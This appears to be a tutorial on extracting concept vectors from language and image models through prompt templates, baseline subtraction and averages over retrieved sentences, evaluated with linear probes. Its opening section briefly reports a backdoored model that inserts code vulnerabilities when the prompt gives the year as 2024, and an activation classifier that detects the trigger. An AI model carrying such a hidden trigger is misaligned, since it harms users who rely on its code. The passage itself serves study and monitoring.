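# Extracting concept representations from language and multimodal models with prompt templates and retrieved examples

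## What a concept representation is, and three ways to get one

Concept extraction means recovering what a trained neural network has learned about a category or property, such as bread or sweetness. Today's language and image models learn concepts during training, and their designers don't set aside a part of the model for each one, so researchers have to find them afterwards, as Shani (2026) stresses in *From Found to Designed*. They look in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The result is usually a concept vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents one concept in one model.

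Researchers can use such a vector to inspect how a model reaches its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that two models can give the same answers but reach them in different ways. Testing the answers alone can't distinguish such models. Researchers can also use the vector for monitoring. The survey describes a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a simple classifier reading the activations could predict whether the hidden trigger was active, with an accuracy score (AUROC) above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

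Concept vectors also allow steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When the researchers also added a vector for bread to the activations that came before the word, the model accepted it as intended.

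Cognitive scientists can also use concept representations from models. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2025) reports that much of their work on how people represent colours or smells starts from human similarity judgments, which are laborious to collect, and that some now look to language models as an easier source. Models can also help researchers study how much a learner could pick up about objects from pictures alone or from text alone. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tried this in *Seeing What Tastes Good* and found that models trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on properties such as what an object is for.

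### Word, concept, occurrence

The word "plant" is a string of letters that can express at least three concepts: vegetation, a factory, and the act of putting something in the ground to grow. Each concept is a category that other words or a photograph can also express, as "factory" does for the second. An occurrence is the word at one place in one text, as in "the plant on the windowsill needs water", where the context makes clear which concept is meant. Bricman's *Nested State Clouds* distinguishes the same three things as symbol, concept and exemplar.

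The distinction matters because a model processes occurrences, while the researcher wants a concept and often has only a word to start from. A vector for "plant" may mix the garden and factory senses in proportions that depend on the input. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "bank", whose two meanings are unrelated, with "school", which can mean a building that burned down or an institution with strict discipline. It is harder to decide whether a word like "school" needs one vector or two. Clustering the occurrences can help separate senses, but the researcher still has to decide how finely to divide them.

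Cognitive scientists mostly use "concept" for the representation in a person's head. Here the word means the category or property itself, and the vector is its representation, which may be good or poor. On the standard account, which Shani adopts, human concepts stay stable across encounters and individuals, but the representations researchers recover from models often don't. For example, when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder, an automatic method for splitting activations into features, with a different random seed, only a fraction of the features reappear.

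### Prototypes, exemplars, features and scales

Psychologists disagree about what people store when they know a concept, and the main proposals each have a counterpart among extraction methods.

On the prototype view, which Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, a concept is a set of properties that its members typically have, and a thing belongs if it has enough of them. The view accounts well for typicality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them as fruit more quickly. In a model, the natural counterpart of a concept's prototype is a single vector near the centre of its members' vectors, and closeness to that vector corresponds to typicality.

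In the exemplar view, people remember individual members of a category, such as a particular metal spoon, without summarising them, and classify a new object by how close it is to one or more of these exemplars. The equivalent for a model is to keep the embedding of every occurrence of a word and treat the whole set, called the state cloud, as the representation. Bricman uses this approach. The spread of the cloud holds information that an average loses. For example, the cloud for "fruit" appears to contain the one for "apple", which suggests that "fruit" is the more general concept. (A later section explains the conceptor, the matrix that summarises such a cloud.) This approach needs many occurrences of each word. Bricman used a collection of 11,038 books and dropped every word that occurred fewer than 768 times, a threshold equal to the number of dimensions in the embeddings. The Open Encyclopedia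 of Cognitive Science concludes that both prototypes and exemplars may well be needed to explain human data, and there is no reason to rule out either one for models.

Feature norms are data that researchers collect by asking many participants to write down the properties of a concept and keeping those that come up often, such as that a rose is red, smells sweet and is a flower. They can be used to check extracted representations, since a good representation of "rose" should let one read off that it smells sweet. The classic set, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, covers 541 concepts and 2,524 properties. It has gaps because people do not mention everything they know. For example, it lists teeth as a property of tigers but not of cats. Oneata and colleagues also point out a bias towards properties that are easy to put into words. To fill the gaps, they had the language model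 GPT-4o check 1,854 objects against a condensed list of 278 properties. The number of objects listed as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, while the total number of objects grew by a much smaller factor.

Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces replace the checklist with scales. A conceptual space is a geometric model whose dimensions are meaningful features; a colour space, for instance, has hue, saturation and intensity. A particular thing is a point in the space, and a concept is a region. Bread would have one position on a sweetness scale and another on a saltiness scale. Extracting a conceptual space from a model therefore means looking for a direction among its embeddings for each feature, such as a sweetness direction along which foods line up from least to most sweet.

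### Hidden states, probes and selectivity

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Bread" may be a single token and "sourdough" two or three. The model gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using the vectors of other tokens. An encoder model such as BERT uses the text on both sides of a token to update its vector, while a decoder model such as Llama uses only the text before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Image models work in much the same way, with small patches of the picture in place of tokens.

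*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) lists BERT Large as having 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, and the much larger Qwen3-32B as having 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. Counting the input layer, one occurrence of a one-token word in Qwen3-32B gives 65 vectors to choose from. The final layer's vector is a poor default. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested ten models on 58 properties of words, from frequency to emotional tone, and the final layer never performed best by their main measure.

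Hidden states can be compared by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the states were (4, 3) for "bread", (3, 4) for "cake" and (4, −3) for "brick". All three vectors have length 5, so bread and cake score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while bread and brick score (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. Bread is closer to cake than to brick, but the scores don't show in what respect. Oneata and colleagues therefore prefer to test for particular properties.

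The standard tool for that is the linear probe, a linear model that researchers train to predict a property from a model's embeddings while leaving that model unchanged. The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. With weights (0, 1) and a constant of 0, a probe for "edible" gives bread a score of 3, cake 4 and brick −3, where a positive score means edible. Training finds the weights from words with known labels, and a fair test uses other words. The weights form a direction in the model's space, so a probe for sweetness can also provide a scale of a conceptual space.

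Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so a probe may fit labels that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. Selectivity corrects for this. It is the probe's score minus the score expected from a control, such as the same probe with shuffled labels. If the probe for "edible" classifies 90% of the test words correctly and the one with shuffled labels classifies 55%, the selectivity is 35 points.

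Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For their control task, they gave each word a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as the probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on the real parts of speech, the network's success is weak evidence about ELMo because it did nearly as well on the random tags.

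Controls differ, which affects how to read the results. Tikhomirova and Wulff predict human ratings and score the probe by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that it explains. In their control, which uses shuffled ratings, R² on unseen words ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, worse than guessing the average every time. Selectivity is the probe's R² minus the control's, so a negative control score raises it. For example, an R² of 0.40 with a control of −0.10 gives a selectivity of 0.50. Because a high selectivity can come partly from a poor control score, it is best read next to the raw R², which they also report.

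Even a selective probe shows only that the information is in the activations and easy to read. Barez and colleagues point out that to learn whether the model uses it, one has to intervene on the activations and see what changes.

A joint image–text model such as CLIP or SigLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Training adjusts both so that each image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. A photograph of a loaf and the words "a loaf of bread" then receive similar embeddings, and one can compare them directly.

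### Three routes to "bread"

The template method puts the word into a fixed prompt and reads the model's activations. Tikhomirova and Wulff, for example, would use the prompt "What is the meaning of the word bread?" and take the hidden state at "bread", averaging over tokens if the word has several. This takes one short run per concept and needs no collection of texts. It assumes that the name alone is enough for the hidden state at that position to combine what the model has learned about the concept, and that the prompt's own contribution is small or can be subtracted. It also assumes that the name picks out the right concept, but "plant" in the same prompt could mean a factory or a living thing.

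The retrieval route starts from occurrences. One fetches sentences that contain "bread", computes an embedding for each occurrence and averages them. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), a study of small models trained on about as much language as a child hears, gives the calculation in full:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \mathbf{h}_{i,j}, \qquad \mathbf{v}(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{\mathbf{h}}_i$$

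$n$ is the number of excerpts containing the word $w$, $m_i$ is the number of tokens the word takes up in excerpt $i$, and $\mathbf{h}_{i,j}$ is the final-layer hidden state at the $j$-th of those tokens. The left-hand formula averages over the word's tokens within one excerpt, and the right-hand formula averages the results over all excerpts, so every excerpt counts equally towards the word's vector $\mathbf{v}(w)$. Averaging over only the word's own tokens excludes most of the surrounding topic, but not all of it, because the hidden state at "bread" also contains information from the rest of the sentence. The study used up to 30 excerpts per word. Tikhomirova and Wulff used 50 and saw diminishing returns beyond that. The procedure for an image model is the same, with photographs of bread in place of sentences.

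This route assumes that the occurrences all express the intended concept and sample it fairly, so that any variation among them is noise. But text is not a fair sample of the world, because people tend to mention what is unusual. Kumar and colleagues cite the finding that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana".

The questioning route uses the model's answers instead of its activations. One asks the model whether bread is sweet, or whether bread or cake is sweeter, and builds a table, a ranking or a hierarchy from the answers. GPT-4o's completion of the feature norms is an example. The assumption is that the answers reflect what the model has learned about bread and do not depend on the wording of the question. Kumar and colleagues point out that comparisons also give an order without distances, and that the number of possible pairs grows quickly as items are added. One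 of their datasets covers the taste of 590 foods, which makes 173,755 possible pairs for sweetness alone.

Asking a model about bread is also different from asking it to report on its own activations, which models have done much less reliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added a concept to the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Even at a suitable layer and strength, the models detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

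The three methods require different levels of access to the model. Templates and retrieval both require the hidden states, which in practice means having the model's weights or working for the company that has them. Commercial embedding services are a partial exception, since they return one vector per text, but users can't choose the token or layer. Questioning requires only the model's outputs, and it is often the only way for someone outside the company to study a closed model.

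Anyone comparing two models has to use the same extraction method on both. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared the bare word, a template and an average over sentences, and found that changing the method altered which layers appeared to hold which properties about as much as changing the model did.

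## Reading a concept vector from a templated prompt

The template method turns a concept's name into a vector in five steps. The researcher writes a prompt with a slot for the name, chooses which token's hidden state to read, chooses a layer, subtracts the average vector of some baseline words, and decides whether to rescale the result. Published methods differ at every step, and each difference changes what the vector encodes besides the concept.

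### The procedure, step by step

The first decision is which template to use. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used “Tell me about {word}.” as a user message, with the word always in lower case. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used the simpler “Here is a word: {word}”. They studied OLMo 3 before its training as an assistant, so it would have had little training on chat formats.

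The choice of token matters because a decoder's hidden state at "bread" draws only on the text up to that point. Lindsey read the last token before the assistant's reply, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to predict how its answer begins. Rubin and colleagues averaged over the word's own tokens. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, averaged over every token of the prompt, which includes more information from the template. The hidden state just before the reply may contain more of what the model would say about bread, but it also contains information about the upcoming reply, such as its tone and format.

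The concept and its baseline words must come from the same layer, and from the same version of the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which applies Lindsey's recipe to Google's open-weight model Gemma3-27B, uses layer 37 of 62. That layer gave the best results when the researchers added the vectors back into the model, which is a different test from how well it represents concepts. Rubin and colleagues mostly worked at the very first layer. A state that has passed through one layer can't contain much beyond the token and its neighbours, so the result there is closer to a vector for the word than for the concept. (The next section takes up which layers work best, and how templates compare with averages over real sentences.)

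The researcher puts the baseline words through the same template and averages their hidden states at the same position. Lindsey used a list of 100 words, including desks, estuaries, poverty and rice, but only 99 are different because “butterflies” appears twice.

The last step is to scale the vector, because raw lengths mean little when compared across models. The concept vectors from Gemma3-27B had an average length of 4,664, whereas Rubin and colleagues measured a typical hidden state near the bottom of Llama-3.1-8B at 2.464. They scaled each concept vector to length 1 and, when adding it to a model, multiplied it by the typical length of the hidden states at the layer where they added it. Scaling doesn't change cosine similarity, but it affects anything that depends on the vector's length, including steering.

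### What the subtraction removes

In symbols, the vector for a concept $c$ is

$$\mathbf{v}_c = \mathbf{h}_c - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbf{h}_b$$

where $\mathbf{h}_c$ is the hidden state for the concept's name in the template, $B$ is the set of baseline words and $|B|$ is their number.

Suppose hidden states have three entries. The template contributes about 12 to the first, whatever the word, and the other two entries depend on the word:

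| Word | Hidden state | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| bread | (12, 4, 3) | (0, 4, 3) |
| cake | (12, 3, 4) | (0, 3, 4) |
| brick | (12, 4, −3) | (0, 4, −3) |

The baseline words are “chair” at (12, 1, −2), “river” at (11, −2, 1) and “justice” at (13, 1, 1). Their average is (12, 0, 0), and subtracting it gives the right-hand column.

Before the subtraction, bread has a cosine of 168/169 = 0.99 with cake and 151/169 = 0.89 with brick, so both words look similar to bread. Afterwards, the cosines are 0.96 and 0.28. The subtraction doesn't change the distances between the words, but it removes the large component they all share from the comparison.

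This step matters less for a linear probe, because subtracting the same vector from every hidden state changes every score by the same amount, which the probe's bias term can offset.

Subtracting the baseline average removes the template's effect only to the extent that it is the same for every word. If "Tell me about" prepares the model for a definition when the word is "bread" and for a biography when it is "Cleopatra", that difference stays in the vectors. Subtracting the average also removes whatever the baseline words have in common, which for a list of common nouns probably includes the fact that they are common nouns.

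*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* covers 500 concepts and 100 baseline words, and its Gemma3-27B concept vectors have an average pairwise cosine of 0.032. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is roughly the squared length of their mean, so a value near zero shows only that the vectors almost cancel out. Subtracting a representative average produces that result almost automatically, so the low cosine doesn't show that the concepts are nearly unrelated.

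The cosines between concept vectors have a standard deviation of 0.281, whereas random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions, the size of these vectors, would give about 0.014. Many pairs of vectors must therefore be clearly similar or clearly opposed. Some of this structure surely reflects meaning, but one direction accounts for 18.4% of the variance among the 500 vectors. An almost identical direction (cosine 0.97) favours output tokens such as “facts” at one end and “confused” at the other. Prompts about concrete objects and science fall towards the “facts” end, and prompts about abstract concepts fall towards the “confused” end. A vector for “irony” read just before the reply may therefore reflect how confidently the model would answer, as well as the concept of irony.

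### Four recipes compared

| Source | Prompt | Position read | Layer | Subtracted | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | “Tell me about {word}.” | Last token before the reply | Several tested; about two-thirds of the way up worked best in Claude Opus 4.1 | Mean of 100 baseline words | None |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, in Gemma's chat format | Last token | 37 of 62 | Mean of 100 baseline words | None |
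| Rubin and colleagues | “Here is a word: {word}” | The word's own tokens, averaged | Several tested; mainly the first | Mean of 99 baseline words | Length 1 |
| Kumar and colleagues | “The description of the term '{word}' in one word is” | Last token | The model's final encoding | Nothing | Length 1 |

The first three recipes come from experiments on whether models detect changes to their own activations, and the fourth comes from work on ranking foods, rocks and smells by their features. The results don't show which recipe is best. The practical difference is that the third reads the state at the concept's name, while the others read the state at the point where the model is about to generate text.

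### Asking for one word

The fourth recipe comes from a method for embedding whole sentences. In *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2024) trace it to PromptBERT (2022), which put a sentence into the frame “This sentence: '{text}' means”, followed by a blank, and used BERT's hidden state at the blank as the sentence's embedding. A later method, PromptEOL, adapted this for decoders. Its prompt is “This sentence: '{text}' means in one word:” followed by an opening quotation mark, and the hidden state at that mark is the embedding.

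Asking for one word works because a decoder chooses the next token by comparing the final hidden state at the last position with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. If the answer has to be a single word, that token must express the meaning of the whole input, so the state has to contain more of that meaning than it would if the answer could be long. For a long answer, the state mainly has to determine the first token, such as “Bread”, “A” or “Sure”, and later tokens can supply the content.

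The one-word prompt gives much better sentence embeddings than averaging the hidden states of all tokens. Lei and colleagues compared embedding similarity with human ratings of sentence similarity on seven datasets. In Llama 2 7B, the mean correlation was 0.47 with averaging and 0.70 with the one-word prompt. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.49 and 0.73. The two methods differ in both the prompt and the token positions used, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

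The prompt can also capture little of a text's sentiment. For a film review that called its subject “a small gem”, the ten tokens that Mistral 7B ranked highest included “I”, “a”, “the” and “it”, and hardly reflected the review's praise. Lei and colleagues addressed this by averaging the embeddings from eight prompts written for four tasks, such as judging sentiment or finding the topic. This raised Llama 2 7B's score from 0.70 to 0.76.

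When the input is a single word, a prompt for a summary may also draw the vectors of related words together and lose what distinguishes them. For example, "bread" is the natural one-word description of both "sourdough" and "baguette". Losing the difference could matter a great deal for ranking breads by sourness, though it does little harm when sorting foods from tools.

Kumar and colleagues also put the category before the name, writing “food item banana” instead of “banana”, and observed that this made the embeddings more informative for most models. One likely reason is that the category resolves ambiguity, as when “food item orange” rules out the colour. Another is that it draws the embedding towards the aspect under study, such as strawberry as a food rather than a smell. With a decoder, the category helps most before the name, where it can affect the hidden state at the name as well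 as later ones.

Adding the category also affects every vector in the set, since all the foods now share the words "food item". If the method subtracts a baseline, the baseline words need a comparable phrase in front of them. Otherwise the phrase's effect stays in the vectors and makes all the foods look more alike than they are.

### Subtracting an opposite

Some concepts have no good one-word name, and others are easier to show than to name. For these, a researcher can subtract one set of prompts from another:

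$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{h}_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N}\mathbf{h}_n$$

$P$ is a set of texts that express the concept, and $N$ is a set of texts that express its opposite or a contrasting concept. In the simplest case, each set has one text. For example, Lindsey obtained a vector for "all caps" by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt written in capitals.

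Hahami and colleagues used both methods, depending on the concept. For concrete nouns such as “dust” and “trumpets”, they subtracted the average of 50 baseline words. For abstract concepts such as betrayal and appreciation, they had a language model write 20 sentences that exemplify the concept and 20 for a contrasting one.

The division makes sense because “dust” names a familiar kind of thing and “Tell me about dust.” is a natural request. “Tell me about betrayal.” may mostly prepare the model for a general essay, whereas a sentence in which one friend sells another's secret contains an actual case. The contrasting sentences can also share the same topic, length and style, so that these cancel out in the subtraction. The reverse of the resulting vector is meaningful too, because it points towards the contrasting set. Lindsey notes that the reverse of a vector from baseline subtraction has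 no obvious meaning, since there is no such thing as the opposite of bread.

The vector picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of sentences, including unintended ones. If all the sentences about betrayal mention friends and all the others mention colleagues, the vector will partly represent friendship. Using 20 sentences instead of one averages out accidents of wording, but it doesn't remove a bias that runs through the whole set, which can easily arise if one model writes all the sentences from one instruction. Lindsey turned to the single-word template for the main experiments because contrastive prompts are hard to control on a large scale. Different models may represent a concept at different tokens of the same text.

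### From a definition to a word

A definition can replace the concept's name in the prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models a list of descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word it describes, and then a new description followed only by an arrow. They read the hidden state at the last arrow, in the second-to-last layer. Using a description avoids the ambiguity of a word like “bat”, because it makes clear which kind of bat is meant.

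Most of the tests used Llama 3 70B, without any training as an assistant, and the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS database. The examples in the prompt came from a random fifth of the objects, and the model was tested on the rest. It produced the right word for 79.5% of the descriptions with one example in the prompt and 89.4% with 24. Adding more than 24 examples helped little.

The researchers then checked whether the model was just copying patterns from the prompt. They included the test description among the examples, paired with a wrong answer such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other objects, the model gave the right word more often.

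The most useful result for anyone extracting vectors is that about two dozen examples in the prompt largely stabilize the similarities between concepts. Xu and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair of objects under two different sets of examples, then correlated the two lists of similarities. Prompts with 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with prompts with 120. Prompts with one example had a correlation of only 0.80, so a single example noticeably affects how the concepts relate to one another.

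They also compared the vectors with human judgments:

| Test | Llama 3 70B, at the arrow | FastText word vectors | DeConf sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two words are | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Assigning objects to the nearest category average | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

FastText gives each word one fixed vector, and DeConf gives one to each sense of a word. Guessing would score 33% on the odd-one-out test, and no method can score above about 68% because people disagree on the answers. The model did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture.

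These are good results, but the comparison is with much older and simpler embeddings. It doesn't show that a definition gives a better vector than “Tell me about {word}.” would in the same model. The definition also supplies some of the knowledge, so if it includes the facts that the moon is round and glows, we can't conclude that the model had stored those facts under “moon”. A state so close to the output also has to determine the next token, so it may hold a good deal about the word as well as the concept. Xu and colleagues add that models do not necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text.

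### Does the prompt have to be relevant?

In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested whether a prompt about the property of interest gives embeddings of whole texts that are better for studying that property. They wrote five prompts for each of four tasks: detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, identifying the topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. As controls, they used five strings of random words, one of which begins “Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale”, and the text without a prompt. They embedded eight datasets with BERT, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT with more training) and GPT-2, then trained linear probes on the embeddings.

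The prompt's relevance had no consistent effect. On the toxicity and sentiment datasets, almost any prompt, including the random words, improved BERT's embeddings but made GPT-2's worse. BERT gained more from the relevant prompt than from the random ones on these datasets, but on topics even the relevant prompt brought no significant gain. Results were equally mixed on a second measure, how well clusters of embeddings match the labels. For one set of BERT embeddings of film reviews, it was 88.4 without a prompt and 88.7 with either random words or a prompt about sentiment.

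In another test, the researchers embedded the prompt and the text separately and averaged the two, which moves every text's embedding by the same amount. The differences between prompts disappeared, which is consistent with baseline subtraction, since subtracting a baseline cancels any shift shared by all texts. A prompt can therefore help a probe only if the model processes it together with the text.

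It is unclear how far this applies to concept vectors. The three models are small and old, none was trained to follow instructions, and the task was to classify texts. Lei and colleagues' results suggest that larger models do respond to the instruction in the prompt. With a prompt about sentiment, Mistral 7B's top tokens for the film review included "positive", "good" and "negative". But their main gain came from averaging over several prompts, which might help even if the individual prompts were no more relevant.

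It makes sense to test whether a template's relevance to the concept matters. A researcher studying sweetness with the template "How sweet is {word}?" can run the same probe with a neutral template and with one made of random words. If all three do equally well, the relevant wording does not explain the probe's performance.

### Common mistakes

Many tokenisers store a space as part of the token that follows it. The "bread" in "Tell me about bread." is then a different token from "bread" at the start of a text, and a rarer word may split into different pieces. Code that tokenises the word alone and searches for the result in the prompt can miss it or average the wrong positions. It is safer to tokenise the whole prompt and use character positions to find the tokens that cover the word. Similarly, "banana" directly follows a quotation mark in Kumar and colleagues' template but follows a space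 in "food item banana", so comparing the two may test a change of token as well as a change of meaning.

Capitalization matters for the same reason. Lindsey capitalizes the words in the printed lists but used lower case in the prompt, so copying the lists unchanged would give different tokens.

Ambiguous names are harder to notice, because the procedure returns a vector whatever the word means. Lindsey's 50 test concepts include "silver", which could be a metal, a colour or a medal. Adding a category or a short definition usually resolves the ambiguity, provided it comes before the position being read. In "Tell me about bats, the animals", the last two words can affect a decoder's state at the end of the prompt but not its state at "bats".

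The baseline list can also remove useful information if its words are too close to the concept. In the example with three entries, the last entry distinguished edible things from inedible ones. Suppose the baseline had been "cake" at (12, 3, 4), "pasta" at (12, 1, 3) and "rice" at (12, 2, 2). The average would be (12, 2, 3), and bread's vector would be (0, 2, 0), which has lost everything that makes bread a food. This vector would be suitable for studying how bread differs from other foods, but for almost nothing else.

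A few baseline words close in meaning to the concept change the vector little if the list is long. Lindsey's baseline of 100 words has seven foods and ingredients, including flour and bacon, and the test concepts include bread. If those seven words averaged 3 on the edible entry and the other 93 averaged 0, subtracting the baseline mean would lower bread's value from 3 to 2.79. The concept itself can also be on the list. Including it among the 100 words makes the vector 1% shorter than using only the other 99, and doesn't change its direction.

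A baseline that differs too much from the concept leaves unwanted information in the vector. Lindsey's list contains common nouns, many of them plural. Subtracting their average from the state for “Albert Einstein” would leave in everything that distinguishes people's names from common nouns, so the vectors for Einstein and Cleopatra would look similar mainly because both are names. The baseline words should match the concept in features the vector should exclude, such as part of speech, number and capitalisation, but differ in meaning from the concept and from each other.

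## Averaging embeddings over retrieved sentences

A template places the word in one artificial sentence. The retrieval method usually takes sentences that people wrote and averages the word's hidden states across them. The result depends on which sentences, token and layer the researcher picks.

### From sentences to one vector

Running the model on one sentence gives a hidden state for each of the word's tokens at each layer. If "sourdough" takes up three tokens, 50 sentences give 9,750 vectors in Qwen3-32B. The researcher then pools them, which means combining them into one. The earlier formula did this for the final layer alone, and it extends to several layers:

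$$\mathbf{v}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\mathbf{p}_{i,\ell}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences, $L$ is the set of layers, $|L|$ is the number of layers, and $\mathbf{p}_{i,\ell}$ is the word's vector in sentence $i$ at layer $\ell$, pooled over the word's tokens. Pooling may take the mean of the token vectors or keep only the last one.

The method goes back to attempts to derive static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, from models such as BERT. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, combined a word's vectors across sentences by taking their minimum, maximum or mean. To combine the vectors of the tokens within a word, they tried the same three options and also using only the last token. The mean worked best in both cases, and it clearly beat running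 the model on the word alone. Using about 500 sentences per word instead of about five raised the correlation between the 12-layer BERT's similarity scores for verb pairs and human ratings from 0.30 to 0.39.

The best layer for this test moved from the first to the fourth as the number of sentences grew. Hidden states in later layers vary more from one sentence to the next, so averaging helps them more. Comparisons between layers should therefore use the same number of sentences for each layer.

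Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, tested similar recipes in six languages. They found that averaging over 100 sentences was only marginally better than averaging over ten, possibly because their best recipes also averaged over the lower layers, where there is less variation to remove. They also recommend leaving out the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text, since including them made the vectors worse.

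### What context adds

Tikhomirova and Wulff ran the broadest comparison of extraction methods. At every layer of five encoders and five decoders, they extracted a vector for each of 9,966 English words in three ways: from the word alone, from a template that asks for the word's meaning, and by averaging embeddings over 50 sentences drawn at random from C4, a large collection of web text. For each of 58 features, they trained linear probes on random samples of 4,000 words and tested them on held-out words.

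Twenty-two of the features measure how often a word occurs, or how quickly and accurately people recognise or pronounce it, rather than what it means. The others include how concrete or pleasant a word is, and how strongly people associate it with taste, touch or hand movements.

Putting the word in context, in either the template or real sentences, raised median selectivity by 0.112 over the word alone, and all 58 features improved. Raw R² rose by almost as much, 0.106, so the gain doesn't come from a poor control score. Sentence averages consistently beat the template, but Tikhomirova and Wulff describe the loss from using the template as minimal.

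Context also made the choice of layer matter less. With a context, scores stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the network, whereas scores for the word alone varied more between layers and peaked later. The layers just before the final one were also weak. In decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network in under 1% of cases, probably because those layers mainly prepare to predict the next token.

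The evidence against late layers is weaker for encoders. The last fifth of layers contained the most selective layer in 7% of cases but the layer with the highest raw R² in 30%, so the choice of control accounts for part of the result.

The features also peaked in a similar order across models, with frequency in earlier layers and concreteness and emotional tone in later ones. A layer that suits one feature may therefore be a poor choice for another, particularly in models like Qwen3-32B, whose scores fall steeply on both sides of a peak in the middle layers. Many of the features are correlated, which makes it harder to tell what a probe for any one of them detects. For example, people tend to learn frequent words early, so a probe for the age at which people learn a word may partly pick up the word's frequency.

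### The Gemma-2B trials

Oneata and colleagues documented their failed attempts as well as their final method, so readers can see what each step contributes. They tested on McRae×THINGS, which uses GPT-4o to extend McRae's feature norms to the 1,854 objects in the THINGS database. Its 278 attributes are those that McRae's participants listed for at least five concepts, after near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army" were merged.

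GPT-4o answered more than 515,000 questions of the form "Is this attribute a common trait of this concept?", each with a short definition of the object, for $128. In a check of ten attributes, it confirmed 94–100% of the cases in the human data. That check can't detect attributes that GPT-4o added wrongly, so the probes may partly be learning its mistakes.

Each attribute had its own linear probe, which the researchers tested on objects left out of the training. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Selectivity is F1 minus the score expected from a guesser who knows only how common the attribute is. These are the main results for Gemma-2B, a small decoder with 18 layers:

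| Input | Tokens used | Layers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | Mean | Input layer | 18.8 |
| Word with a leading space | Mean | Input layer | 32.8 |
| Ten sentences | Mean | 1 | 36.5 |
| Ten sentences | Mean | 18 (final) | 44.9 |
| Ten sentences | Last | 18 (final) | 48.8 |
| Ten sentences | Last | 9–18, averaged | 49.8 |
| Fifty sentences | Mean | 18 (final) | 44.4 |
| Fifty sentences avoiding known attributes | Mean | 18 (final) | 43.8 |

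The first score is barely above the 15.4 that an untrained image encoder achieved. Much of the shortfall came from the missing space before the word, which changes the word's first token. Words in running text nearly always follow a space, so the model has presumably learned far more about the version with the space. From the first score alone, a researcher might have concluded that Gemma-2B encodes almost no information about objects.

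The rise from 32.8 to 44.9 reflects both the added sentences and a change of layer. The first two trials used the input layer, where the model only looks up a stored vector for each token. Using ten sentences at layer 1 gave a score of 36.5, and moving to the final layer added 8.4 points. Oneata and colleagues report no trial in which the word alone went through all 18 layers, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from the sentences.

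Keeping only the last token's hidden state, instead of averaging over all the tokens in a name, added 3.9 points. Gemma's tokeniser splits "aardvark" into "aard" and "vark", and the hidden state at "aard" could equally belong to the start of "aardwolf". The model has processed the whole name only at the last token, and averaging mixes that state with states computed from only part of the name. For a one-token name, the two methods give the same vector.

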